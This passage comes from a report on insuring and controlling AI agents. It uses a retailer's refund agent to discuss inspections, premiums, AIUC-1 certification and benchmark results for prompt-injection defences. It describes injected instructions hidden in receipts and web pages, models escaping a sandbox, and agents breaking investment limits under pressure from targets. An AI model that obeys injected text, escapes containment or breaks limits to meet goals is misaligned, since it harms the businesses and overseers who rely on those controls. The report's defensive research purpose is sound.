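| Reading the live settings or code | The payment system has a $5,000 cap today | Whether the agent can pay people some other way |
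| Testing the running system | The cap stopped the inspector's attempts to exceed it | Attacks the inspector didn't try, and later changes |
| Continuous data | The cap stayed on, and at the same level, throughout the policy | Losses the data don't capture, such as harm from bad advice |

#### Reading code

*Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether inspectors could judge an agent from its code without running it. The test covered ten applications that use AutoGen, an open-source toolkit for building agents. Three researchers rated each application's autonomy as lower, middle or higher on five attributes: the actions it can take, the environment it runs in, how its agents pass work to one another, when it consults a person, and how well people can see what it is doing. For example, an agent that can use only preset tools gets a middle rating for actions,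 while one that can run any code gets a higher rating.

Eight of the ten applications could run any code, and seven never consulted the user after starting. All ten kept logs or offered something better, such as a dashboard. Several were general platforms that let each customer choose the settings, so an insurer would need to read the customer's configuration as well as the product's code.

The researchers agreed fairly well overall, scoring 0.64 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But they scored only 0.30 on actions, the attribute closest to permission scope. Developers can add their own tools to AutoGen or combine it with other software, which makes it hard to find everything an agent can do. An insurer whose inspectors disagreed this much would charge similar businesses different prices. The retailer's inspector would do better to start with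 the payment system, which has its own record of what the agent's credentials allow.

Cihon and colleagues also describe an AutoGen setting that can look stricter than it is. It makes an agent ask for human input after every step, but if the developer has also set an automatic reply, the agent may carry on after a delay. An inspector who missed the automatic reply would record a human review point that may not stop the agent when the reviewer is away.

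*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) argues that code also doesn't show how people use an agent. The paper proposes measuring the least human involvement an agent needs to reach a chosen level of accuracy. An underwriter could compare that minimum with the number of staff the retailer assigns to the job.

#### Running tests

Trout and colleagues describe four kinds of test. Benchmarks give standard scores that help compare models but are less useful for pricing a particular deployment. Performance evaluations measure how often a system fails in the conditions it will face. In red teaming, testers attack the system to find out how badly it can fail. In chaos testing, they break part of it to see whether the rest keeps working.

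A performance evaluation of the refund agent would estimate how many ordinary refunds it gets wrong. A red team would try to get around the cap. A chaos test might disconnect the payment system mid-conversation to see whether the agent hands over to staff. Ordinary errors depend heavily on the model, so an insurer that uses performance evaluations is relying on evidence about the model as well as on controls.

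Trout and colleagues want insurers to repeat these tests regularly and to charge lower premiums to applicants who give testers more access.

#### Continuous data

Trout and colleagues expect model providers and cloud companies eventually to supply insurers with continuous data, much as devices in commercial vehicles report driver behavior. A provider could report which version of the model a business uses, whether its content filter is on, which tools the agent calls and how often human checkpoints are triggered. The data could also show that a customer support agent had started giving financial advice.

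But a provider sees only what passes between the retailer's software and the model. It could see the agent request a $38 refund but not know what cap the payment system enforces. The retailer's payment records are therefore better evidence of the cap than the provider's records, which are better for establishing which model was running.

Until these partnerships exist, Trout and colleagues recommend frequent audits in two rounds, with time between them for the policyholder to fix problems. A business that didn't fix them would pay more or lose its cover at renewal. These audits are expensive, which matters for small businesses. Cowbell launched a separate AI agent liability policy for small and medium-sized firms in November 2026 (Rosanes, 2026, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*). For firms of this size, Trout and colleagues suggest copying the automated external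 scans that cyber insurers use to assess a company in minutes. These scans can find an exposed server, but they can't read a refund cap inside a payment system. Unless software suppliers report such settings automatically, small firms' cover may depend largely on what the firms say about themselves.

### From checks to a premium

Trout and colleagues give a formula for using this information to set a price:

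premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) / (1 − profit margin)

Severity is the cost of a failure, probability is the chance of a failure per use, and exposure is the amount of use. The other three terms adjust the price for the system's features and safeguards, the industry, and the chance of many claims at once.

The retailer's expected loss from ordinary refund errors is $146,000 a year. Suppose the insurer offers a 20% discount for good controls, adds 10% for accumulation risk, makes no adjustment for the sector and wants a margin of 10% of the premium. With no deductible, the premium would be about $142,800.

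The formula makes it easy to count a control twice. If testers measured the agent's error rate with the retailer's human review point switched on, that rate already excludes any mistakes the reviewers caught. A further discount for the review point would make the premium too low. The insurer should give discounts only for controls that the test left out.

Insurers also have little evidence about how large the discounts should be. Trout and colleagues cite differences of up to about 40% in nuclear insurance and discounts of up to 25% in cyber insurance, but these figures come from other kinds of risk. They suggest a composite score for AI agents, modelled on the Insurance Services Office's 0 to 105.5 rating of local fire services. The Office also uses over 1,200 data points to rate how well communities adopt and enforce building codes. In support of such ratings, they cite an estimate that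 updated building codes save $11 for every $1 they cost. That estimate supports the codes, but it doesn't show that a similar score for AI agents would predict losses. An insurer would need claims data to decide how many points to give for a control such as a refund cap.

### The AIUC-1 certificate

A certificate could save each insurer from repeating these checks. AIUC has written a standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, for this purpose. Rune Kvist of AIUC described the standard as "precise enough that you can go and audit companies against it" in *Who Is Accountable for AI?* (2025), an interview published by the law firm Orrick.

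The version released on 15 July 2026, which AIUC attached to its filing, has 51 requirements in force.

| Area | Requirements |
|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 |
| Security | 10 |
| Safety | 12 |
| Reliability | 4 |
| Accountability | 15 |
| Society (misuse for cyberattacks or weapons) | 2 |

At least five of the 51 are optional. Six involve testing by outside experts at least every three months. One of the six, a test of whether the agent can misuse its tools, is mandatory according to myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing of tool calls*, an unofficial copy of the standard.

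A company gets its certificate in five steps.

1. The company chooses which agent to certify and works out which requirements apply to it.
2. AIUC identifies gaps and helps the company fix them, according to the audit firm Schellman.
3. AIUC tests the agent for problems such as hallucinations, prompt injection, data leaks and unsafe use of tools.
4. An outside auditor, which AIUC has accredited, examines the company's controls.
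5. AIUC reviews the evidence and issues the certificate.

Fin, which makes AI customer service agents, says in its guide *AIUC-1 Certification* that the process takes roughly four to ten weeks and that the certificate lasts 12 months, provided the technical tests continue at least quarterly.

Auditors give different accounts of what the audit covers. The accounting firm Sensiba, which has provisional accreditation, says the auditor must review production code, configuration and logs. *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, from the British standards organisation BSI, describes an audit of governance, policies, processes and operational controls. An underwriter should therefore ask whether the auditor saw the refund cap in the payment system or only in a policy document.

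#### What the requirements cover

AIUC divides the controls under each requirement into core and supplementary ones. The supplementary column below also includes controls from optional requirements.

| Control | Core | Supplementary or optional |
|---|---|---|
| Permission scope | Limits on data access, and tool use restricted to approved functions | A separate identity for each agent, and permissions that last for one subtask |
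| Human review point | No general rule that a person must approve sensitive actions | Human approval for sensitive tool use, and flags on risky outputs for review |
| Log | Inputs, processing steps, outputs and tool calls | A full record of actions and approvals, in a form that reveals tampering |
| Rate limit | Rate limits and transaction caps on tool use | Regular reviews of how the agent uses its tools |
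| Fallback procedure | Written plans for security breaches, harmful outputs and hallucinations | Ways for users to pause, stop or redirect the agent |

The standard requires transaction caps but doesn't set their size. A bank and a shop need different limits, and AIUC leaves each business to decide how much risk to accept. An underwriter therefore can't calculate a maximum loss from the certificate alone.

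The standard also accepts some instructed controls. To keep passwords out of code an agent writes, for example, a company may either guide the model with standing instructions or scan the finished code. If the software blocks files that fail the scan, the scan is an enforced control and should get a larger discount than the instruction.

The core controls for failure plans include measures such as freezing the system, but not a drill to check that the freeze works. AIUC's own advice to the Financial Stability Board is stricter, because it recommends testing whether staff can pause an agent or put it into a safe state.

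#### What the certificate leaves out

Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), a guide from a company that sells AI security testing, reports over 5,000 test scenarios. If an agent passed 5,000 tests drawn at random from real conversations, a tester could be 95% confident that its failure rate was below about 0.06%. At the retailer's 365,000 conversations a year, that would still allow up to 219 failures. The AIUC-1 scenarios simulate attacks and are not a random sample of conversations, so passing them is weaker evidence about everyday refunds.

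Mindgard also found no published procedure for handling a company that fails a quarterly test. An insurer that makes the certificate a condition of cover should write its own procedure.

The certificate may also cover something other than the system the policyholder uses. The security executive Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the company seeking certification, often a vendor, decides which agent, tools and data flows to include. If the retailer buys a certified refund agent and raises the approval threshold from $100 to $5,000, the vendor's certificate doesn't show that the new setting is safe. AIUC itself recommends in its filing that financial firms check their own configuration even if the provider has a certificate.

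### A certifier that sells insurance

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance to certified companies. The security researcher Zack Korman argues that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. Zeltser compares this arrangement to credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and ratings became inflated. The auditors have a similar problem, because the company seeking a certificate chooses its auditor and can hire a different one the next year.

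AIUC's founders reply that the insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because they lose money when certified agents cause claims. Kvist told Fortune (2025) more broadly that insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk". The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* similarly argues that AI developers should have to buy liability insurance instead of choosing their own safety auditors, because insurers would risk their own capital on their assessments.

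How well this works for AIUC depends on how much of a loss it bears. According to Mindgard, AIUC designs and prices policies for a licensed insurer but isn't one itself, with Beazley named as a partner. The licensed insurer pays the claims, and AIUC earns commission that may rise when claims are low. AIUC would lose commission, and perhaps its partner, if certified agents performed badly, but this is a weaker incentive than paying the claims itself. It also applies only to certified agents insured through AIUC. If a company gets a certificate but buys no insurance, AIUC risks only its reputation if the agent fails.

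In its filing, AIUC discloses its commercial interest and warns that relying on a few certifiers or testing methods could produce "correlated false confidence". For insurers, this is another form of accumulation risk, because if the test scenarios miss a type of attack, every agent that passed could be vulnerable to it.

Insurers could test whether the certificate works by comparing losses from certified agents with losses from uncertified agents doing similar jobs, but it is too early to have enough claims data. According to AgentCertified, a website about agent certification, the voice software company ElevenLabs became the first holder of an AIUC-1-backed policy in February 2026, so no such policy has yet run for a full year.

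### Excluding the provider's model

Trout and colleagues compare their proposed exclusion for failures of the provider's model to the way insurers limit cover for business interrupted by a supplier's failure. Most losses from the refund agent would involve a model error, even if a bad setting then let the error through, so excluding every loss involving a hallucination would leave out much of what the retailer wanted to insure. Trout and colleagues therefore want the exclusion worded narrowly and clearly.

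The reason for the exclusion, accumulation risk, also doesn't apply to isolated errors. A faulty update or an outage could cause losses for all the retailers at once, but a single misread receipt would not. An insurer could cap its total payments for any single provider failure and still cover isolated mistakes. It would then need performance tests that include the model in order to price those mistakes.

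The policy must also define what counts as a single loss. Suppose an attacker takes $15,000 from the retailer in $80 refunds over three days, and the policy has a $1,000 deductible per claim. The insurer pays nothing if each refund is a separate claim, but $14,000 if they all form one claim. Insurers and policyholders have long fought over such definitions, and billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two. Trout and colleagues suggest that an AI policy state explicitly whether, for example, similar hallucinations caused by one bad dataset count as a single loss.

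### Reconstructing a wrong refund

To apply such an exclusion to a case like the $2,000 refund sent to the wrong person, the insurer's claims adjuster would first look up the payment system's settings for that day. If staff had raised the approval threshold to $5,000, the retailer's own decision allowed the refund to go out without review.

The adjuster would then read everything the model received. The log might contain a receipt with hidden instructions, or an old returns policy that the retailer's software had retrieved by mistake. The retailer might also have pressed the agent, in its standing instructions, to settle every complaint immediately. Trout and colleagues include retrieved documents and standing instructions among the things to check before blaming the model.

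If the inputs look sound, the adjuster can send the same request to the same version of the model without the retailer's software. If the model repeatedly reports an approval that was never given, the fault probably lies with the model. If it does so only when the retailer's instructions are included, those instructions probably contributed. But failing to reproduce the error proves little. If the model makes this mistake once in 50,000 attempts, 100 repeats have only a 0.2% chance of showing it. The provider may also have withdrawn that version before the claim is filed.

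Researchers might one day explain such an error by examining the model's internals. Trout and colleagues doubt this will be practical soon, because the tools are immature and providers would have to give investigators extensive access.

Even after a complete investigation, the adjuster may find that both the model and the retailer's threshold were at fault, so the contract has to specify who pays in that case. Fault in the threshold is much easier to establish than fault in the model, because it takes only a dated record of one setting. This is a good reason to base cover on whether the required controls were working, and to use the model exclusion only for failures that affect many customers.

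An insurance policy that combined a broad model exclusion with strict conditions on controls could leave the retailer with little cover. The exclusion would apply if the model caused the loss, and the insurer could refuse the claim if a required control was off. The insurance would still cover a mistake in settings that met its conditions, such as retrieving the wrong returns policy, but the retailer would have to prove that the mistake caused the loss.

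Without logs, the adjuster can't complete any of these steps and must rely almost entirely on the retailer's account. That account may be unreliable, because the retailer would be paid for a configuration error but not for a model failure. The agent's explanation may also be unreliable. AIUC advises against treating a model's written reasoning as a reliable account of what it did, because it may not match the steps the model actually used.

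AIUC recommends recording what the system received and did, including its inputs and outputs, the documents it retrieved, its tool calls and their results, the permissions it used, the limits that blocked or allowed each action, and any human approvals. The log should contain the text of any web page the agent read, not just the address, because an attacker can later remove an injected instruction from the page.

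Businesses also have a reason not to keep such detailed records. A log that proves the retailer raised its threshold could help a customer sue it. Trout and colleagues report that companies sometimes hide forensic findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence. An insurer can counter this by making the log a condition of paying claims.

### Logs and oversight in European law

For some systems, the law also requires logs. Article 26 of the European Union's AI Act applies to deployers of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and credit decisions. Deployers must keep automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months. They must also assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The kettle retailer's refund agent would probably fall outside the high-risk category.

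The Act, as adopted in 2024, set these duties to apply from 2 August 2026, and AgentCertified gives the same month. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit. An insurer should confirm which date applies before treating a missing log as a breach of the law.

An AIUC-1 certificate doesn't show that a deployer meets these duties. AgentCertified notes that the standard doesn't map to them, although AIUC does require companies to document which laws apply to them and how they will comply. The standard calls for "appropriate" log retention without setting a minimum period, and treats human approval of sensitive actions as supplementary.

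Keeping logs for six months may also be too short for insurance. An injury claim over the refund agent's advice could arrive a year later. An insurer that wants to know what the agent said should require the retailer to keep them for as long as a customer can sue.

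## Experiments on permissions, rate limits and fallbacks

An inspector can confirm that a control is switched on, but not how much harm it prevents. To measure that, researchers run the same model on the same tasks with and without the control. Several groups have done this for permission scopes, mostly to see whether the scopes stop prompt injection. They have tested spending caps and fallback procedures much less.

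Many of these tests use AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces in which an agent handles email, bank payments, team messages and travel bookings. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 attack cases, in which something the agent reads contains an attacker's instruction. Attack success is the share of attack cases in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Task completion is the share of ordinary tasks the agent finishes when nobody is attacking it. An insurer needs both figures, because an agent that does nothing would have an attack success rate of zero.

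### Checking each action against rules

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, enforced least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the permissions its task requires. Their software checks every request an agent makes to a tool. In the retailer's case it would work like this:

1. A language model reads the task and the list of tools, and writes the first rules. These might allow the agent to look up the customer's order and refund up to $100.
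2. The agent proposes a tool call, which consists of the tool's name and details such as the amount and the card.
3. Ordinary software compares the call with the rules for that tool, starting with those that forbid something. If no rule allows the call, the software blocks it.
4. The agent receives an error message giving the reason, so it can continue with the rest of the task.
5. When the agent learns something new, the language model may propose different rules. A solver (a program that checks logical statements) works out whether they would permit anything the old rules did not. Narrower rules take effect immediately, and wider ones need approval.

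Once the order record shows which card the customer used, a rule change that restricts refunds to that card needs no one's approval. A receipt with a false claim about a manager's permission might lead the language model to propose wider rules, but the solver would flag them. Only 6% of the rule changes in the AgentDojo tests needed approval.

In those tests, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% with little effect on task completion. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, it reduced the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues approved every wider rule automatically, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the rules instead, no AgentDojo attack succeeded.

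Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *KAIROS*, retested Progent on AgentDojo with GPT-4.1 and got a less favourable result. Attack success fell from 47.0% to 11.5%, a 76% reduction compared with 97% in the original test, and task completion fell from 82.7% to 78.2%. The models and test settings differed, and Hempel and colleagues were comparing Progent with their own system, so neither the 76% nor the 97% is a safe estimate for another business. An insurer that based a discount on the 2025 result alone could easily make it too large.

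Progent also assumes that the user is honest. This is reasonable for an assistant that works for its owner, but the refund agent's users are customers, some of whom are trying to cheat. The retailer should therefore write fixed rules in advance. Progent supports these, and the model's rules can't override them. An underwriter can read fixed rules as easily as a refund cap. Ordinary software also enforces the rules that a model writes for each task, but these are harder to rely on because their quality depends on the model. When Shi and colleagues had different models write the rules, attack success ranged from about 1% to just under 5%.

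### Planning before reading

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, separates trusted instructions from untrusted data. It divides the agent's work between two models, as Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues explain in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026).

1. A planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program for the whole job before any outside text arrives.
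2. Software runs the program and stores the results where the planning model can't see them.
3. If the program needs to interpret some text, a second model, which has no tools, reads the text and returns an answer.
4. The software tracks where each piece of data came from and can stop it from going somewhere a policy forbids.

To handle a refund request for a cracked kettle, the program might look up the order, have the second model check whether the receipt matches it, and refund the price to the card used for the purchase. Text hidden in the receipt could change the second model's answer, but it couldn't add another refund or recipient because the program was already written.

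Peters-Gill and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the original CaMeL, tested whether this protection survives when several agents work together. They divided AgentDojo's tools among specialised agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% succeeded when every agent used it separately. Those that still succeeded all did so because one agent passed outside text to another as part of an instruction. No attack succeeded when the agents had to keep instructions and outside data separate in their messages to each other. With 949 attacks per model, this result is still consistent with a true success rate of up to 0.4%.

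An insurer therefore can't assume that two agents with separate certificates are safe when a business connects them. The tests also left out the data policies in step 4, so the results show whether outside text could change the plan, but not whether a permitted step could send private data to the wrong place.

CaMeL made much less difference with newer models. Without a defence, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the GPT-5.5 result may be due to the choice of attacks in this benchmark, since attackers who adapt have beaten every leading model tried in larger tests.

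### Holding an action before it takes effect

Hempel and colleagues' system, KAIROS, runs an agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent can affect the outside world only through channels its operator controls. KAIROS can allow, block or delay the agent's actions.

1. The operator writes a policy that lists the trusted sources, the sensitive data and who may receive it.
2. Software checks each file change and network request against the policy. It refuses anything the policy explicitly forbids. It releases an action if details such as the recipient came from a trusted source and the recipient may have the data.
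3. It holds everything else. File changes go into a temporary copy and outgoing requests wait, while the agent carries on with a placeholder reply.
4. Before a held action takes effect, a person or another model looks at what the agent has done and releases or refuses it. If the answer is no, the software discards the change.

This is a form of rollback, but it works only on actions that haven't happened yet. KAIROS can hold a refund request and then cancel it, but it can't recover the money after the bank has paid. An underwriter who hears that a system "supports rollback" should ask which actions it can hold and which it would have to reverse afterwards. KAIROS also can't hold some requests, because the agent needs the answer before it can continue.

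On AgentDojo with GPT-4.1, KAIROS reduced attack success from 47.0% to 2.7%. The agent completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks, compared with 82.7% without a defence, a difference of about two tasks in a single run. When the researchers refused every action that the policy could not approve by itself, attack success hardly changed, but task completion fell to 42.7%. The fixed policy therefore provided nearly all the protection, and the second model's review kept task completion high.

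Attackers who rewrote their text after each failure did better. In a separate test with GPT-4o mini, they succeeded 8.8% of the time against KAIROS, compared with 52.4% against an undefended agent. The attacks that still worked were on tasks where the user had told the agent to follow a document.

These results don't show that the sandbox is secure. AgentDojo's tools are simulated, so Hempel and colleagues replaced the sandbox with an adapter and tested only the decisions about what to release. They assumed that no agent escapes, an assumption that failed in July 2026 when OpenAI's models broke out through a flaw in a proxy. They measured only the delay on the real sandbox, which was about two milliseconds per file operation.

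### The cost in unfinished work

An agent can plan all but 6 of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks from the start, so it is easy to restrict the agent without losing much work. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) includes 60 tasks that an agent can't plan fully in advance. They involve shopping, software project management and everyday errands, and the agent must follow some of the instructions it finds, such as a request to log in before paying.

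The table puts Li and colleagues' figures beside those of Hempel and colleagues, who tested KAIROS on both benchmarks.

| Benchmark and model | Control | Attack success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4.1 | None | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4.1 | Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4.1 | CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4.1 | KAIROS | 2.7% | 85.1% |
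| AgentDyn, GPT-4o | None | 37.8% | 53.3% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o | Progent | 1.7% | 6.7% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o | CaMeL | 0% | 0% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o | KAIROS | 1.7% | 51.7% |

CaMeL completed none of the AgentDyn tasks with any of the four models in Li and colleagues' main comparison, because it fixes its program before the agent learns what the task requires. Progent completed 3% to 25% of the tasks, while undefended agents completed 10% to 60%. Progent's rules became less accurate as the number of tools grew, and over a long task they eventually blocked almost everything useful.

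With KAIROS, the agent kept most of its usefulness on ordinary tasks, but during attacks it completed only 37.1% of users' tasks, compared with 55.5% without a defence. Holding one action lowered the success rate only slightly, but tasks that continued past two or more held actions succeeded at only 62% of the usual rate.

The loss of useful work may be smaller with better models. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on 112 professional tasks in which agents delegate work to one another. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

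For the retailer, losing this much work could cost more than the attacks. If CaMeL reduced the refund agent's completion rate as much as it did GPT-4.1's on AgentDojo, staff would have to handle about 447 more conversations a day. At an assumed $5 each, this would cost about $816,000 a year. In the earlier example, attacks cost a retailer without a cap an average of $60,000 a year, and the $5,000 daily cap reduced this to $3,750, so the cap is the better place for this retailer to start. A hospital might decide differently, since one leaked file could cost it far more than $80 and a payment cap wouldn't prevent the leak.

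Attack success rates also apply to only a single attempt, and attackers can keep trying. If each attempt has a 2.7% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 50 times has about a 75% chance of succeeding at least once. Permission checks therefore make losses less frequent, but the retailer still needs a cap to limit the size of a loss.

### The rule of two

The rule of two, which Trout and colleagues recommend to insurers, comes from Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). It allows an agent only two of three capabilities: processing untrusted input, accessing private data, and communicating externally. An attacker needs all three to steal data through prompt injection, because the malicious instructions arrive in the untrusted input and the private data leaves through external communication. Removing any one capability therefore prevents the theft.

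Meta applies the rule to an email assistant. The assistant could read only messages from trusted senders, or work in a test environment with no private data. Or it could read everything but send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked them. If a job needs all three capabilities, Meta says a person must approve the agent's actions or the business must have another reliable way to check them.

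The refund agent has to read complaints and orders to do its job, so the retailer has to restrict what it can do with them. Sending refunds only to the card that paid is close to Meta's third option, because an outsider gains nothing from a refund to somebody else's card. A dishonest customer can still gain because the refund goes to their own card, so the retailer still depends on the daily cap for refunds too small for staff to review.

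Meta describes the reduction in risk as deterministic but reports no experiment. The logic is sound for the type of attack it describes, but Meta says that following the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes, hallucinations or excessive privileges, and that a user may approve a warning without thinking. The rule also treats each capability as either present or absent, so access to one order counts the same as access to the whole customer database, although a breach of the database would cost far more. An underwriter can use the rule to decide which applicants need a closer look, but not to set a price.

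### Rules that exist only in the prompt

Enforcing rules can also prevent an agent's mistakes when there is no attacker. *PowerLens* (2026) compared a battery-saving phone agent's choices before and after software checked them. Before the check, 17.0% broke a safety constraint, for example by switching off something the user needed during a meeting or while navigating. After the check, 0.59% did, mostly in situations the rules didn't cover.

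The researchers then gave the agent harmful instructions, such as switching off every service whatever the consequences. Violations rose to 24.5% without the check. Fixed prohibitions reduced them to 7.9%, and adding rules that depended on the situation reduced them to 1.6%. The situational rules let the agent restrict location tracking while the user was reading indoors, but not during a journey. Similarly, the retailer could allow larger automatic refunds for returned items that its warehouse has already received.

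A written instruction is less reliable, partly because the model may lack the facts needed to follow it. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), the agents broke an organisation's rules in 54 to 59 of 60 risky cases, depending on the model. Adding the rules to the prompt helped some models, but inconsistently, because the prompt still lacked the facts about particular people and records that the rules depended on. Similarly, the refund agent couldn't reliably follow "do not refund an item we have already replaced" if the order record didn't show replacements. A payment system connected to the warehouse could check whether the item had been replaced.

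Clear, frequent reminders may not be enough to keep an agent within its constraints. In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026), agents received their constraints at every step of tasks such as delivering packages and could still break them. The researchers added a monitor that predicted violations. When it predicted one, it either warned the model or replaced the model's action with one from a second copy whose only job was to follow the rules. For every combination of model and task, at least one of these methods reduced violations.

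Instructions may also lose their effect during a long conversation. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) finds that rules prohibiting something lose their effect sooner than rules requiring something. "Never refund more than $100" is a prohibition, but the experiment used harmless rules about style and formatting, and a model may follow a rule about money more reliably.

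#### Pressure from targets

A business can also encourage violations by giving an agent a difficult target. In *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, Ling, Han and Wang (2026) put eight models in simulated jobs such as setting wages and managing investments. The simulation recorded violations of legal and other limits but did not prevent them. The share of actions that were violations ranged from 8.5% to 40.6% across the models.

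One test set a limit on how much of a portfolio an agent could put into a single investment. No model exceeded the limit when a user asked it to, but two did so in more than 90% of their actions when they had only a target for returns. A tester who only asked the agent to exceed the limit would have missed these violations.

Ling and colleagues then ran the investment job for 30 periods and raised the target every ten. All eight models stayed within the limit for the first ten periods. When the target rose beyond what a permitted trade could achieve, an average of 87.5% of their actions broke the limit. No model broke it in a comparison run where the target stayed the same. GLM-5 and GPT-5.4 had the fewest violations in the main benchmark, but after the target first rose, 90% of GLM-5's actions and 100% of GPT-5.4's broke the limit.

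The targets were deliberately impossible to meet within the rules, so these rates don't predict how agents behave under ordinary pressure. But they give an underwriter a reason to read the targets in an agent's instructions. If the retailer told its agent to settle 95% of complaints without involving staff, the agent might start paying claims it should refuse. The $100 limit in the payment system would still hold, but the agent could make more bad refunds below it.

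#### How often developers rely on instructions

Developers leave many rules to the model even when ordinary software could check them. In the agent programs that *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) examines, code enforced 78% of all constraints. But for 67% of the constraints that developers put in prompts, the program never checked that the model complied. Code could have checked 268 of these, such as limits on the length of a list or a fixed set of permitted names.

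Developers left 20.5% of constraints to the prompt alone where the model's output affected a decision, only slightly less than the 22.1% elsewhere. An insurer could ask an applicant to list the rules that appear only in prompts and to move into code any that software can check. For the refund agent, the rules to move would include every rule about an amount, a card or a date.

### Caps and fallback drills

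The main tests of Progent, CaMeL and KAIROS don't compare an agent with a daily spending cap to one without. Progent can limit the size of a single refund, but its rules apply to one call at a time and can't add up the day's refunds, so the payment system has to do that.

The nearest evidence is in *AgentLTL* (2026), where software enforced rules about an agent's tool calls, including their order and number. When the software blocked a call under these two types of rule and sent a warning, the models repeated the call less than 1.1% of the time. For rules about the details of a call, they repeated it 4.08% of the time. This suggests that an agent that reaches a limit will usually stop making the same request. It doesn't show what the agent does next, because a model that gave up the blocked call was counted as complying.

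An insurer can work out the most that a working refund cap allows without an experiment. But it needs evidence about how many honest customers the cap delays and whether the agent can give money away in other forms, such as vouchers or free replacements. The retailer could answer the first question by applying different caps to last year's refund records. An inspector could answer the second by listing every tool that gives the customer something of value.

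Fallback procedures need testing more, because they can look complete on paper but fail when staff use them. KAIROS's tests covered actions that the system refused, not breakdowns in the middle of a job. For example, if the connection fails after a refund goes out but before the agent receives confirmation, the agent may issue the refund again.

The retailer could test for this by deliberately causing faults, a method called chaos testing that Trout and colleagues recommend. It could replay 100 complaints in a test copy of its system, disconnect the payment system at a random point in each, and count how many reached staff with an accurate record and no duplicate payment. Repeating the test with the fallback procedure switched off would show how much the procedure helped. If all 100 complaints passed with the procedure on, the retailer could be 95% confident that the procedure fails less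 than about 3% of the time, provided real breakdowns resemble the simulated ones.

### Harm within the rules

The refund agent's ordinary mistakes, which cost $146,000 a year in the earlier example, would pass every check described so far. Shi and colleagues exclude this kind of harm from Progent's scope. They also removed two AgentDojo attacks that steered the agent towards a different, legitimate hotel, because Progent has no rule against booking a legitimate hotel.

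*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) describes the same limit in a stricter system. The software ties each approval to the exact request, so changing the recipient afterwards cancels the approval. With GPT-4o mini on AgentDojo, it reduced attack success from 31.48% to 0.64%, but also reduced task completion from 70.10% to 60.82%. An approved action can still involve the wrong person or file if the policy is too general. The retailer's payment system would pay exactly the refund that staff approved, even if they should not have approved it.

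Controls on actions can also miss leaks. Ma and Schmid tested a defence called Faramesh, which stopped every attack on Agent Security Bench. On a separate test of whether agents reveal private data in their answers or in messages to one another, the leak rate with Faramesh was 93.95%, the same as with no defence. SecureClaw reduced the rate to 3.23% by giving the model a short summary and a reference number instead of the full data. The retailer could do something similar with card details, which the refund agent never needs to see.

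False statements are harder to control. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes a test in which an agent booked the hotel its user asked for but also repeated reviews containing an attacker's recommendation of another hotel. The benchmark counted this as a successful attack. The researchers disagreed because their policy allowed the agent to show public reviews to the user. The refund agent could pass on false safety advice from a product review in the same way.

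A set of permissions can also be too broad for the task. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there. Isolation doesn't solve this. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that an agent in a sandbox can still send out sensitive data if the sandbox permits email. Progent's rule writer also allowed too much on Agent Security Bench, where most of the successful attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of the tools the task needed.

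An underwriter can look for excess permissions by comparing the agent's credentials with its log. If the refund agent has been able to cancel orders for a year and has never needed to, the retailer can remove that permission without losing any work.

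## Studies of human review

Software that checks an agent's actions, such as KAIROS, often leaves the hardest cases to a person. This works only if the software holds the action for review and the reviewer recognises a bad one. The software is easy to test. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), a study of controls for robots, an approval gate blocked every high-risk request that lacked approval. But the experiment assigned approvals at random, so it tested the gate and not a reviewer's judgment.

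Two habits weaken that judgment. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, where a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm. A clerk at the kitchen retailer makes an error of commission by approving a $140 refund on the agent's recommendation when the order record shows that a replacement has already gone out. Approval fatigue comes from volume. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how people who repeatedly have to click "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

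### How often people approve

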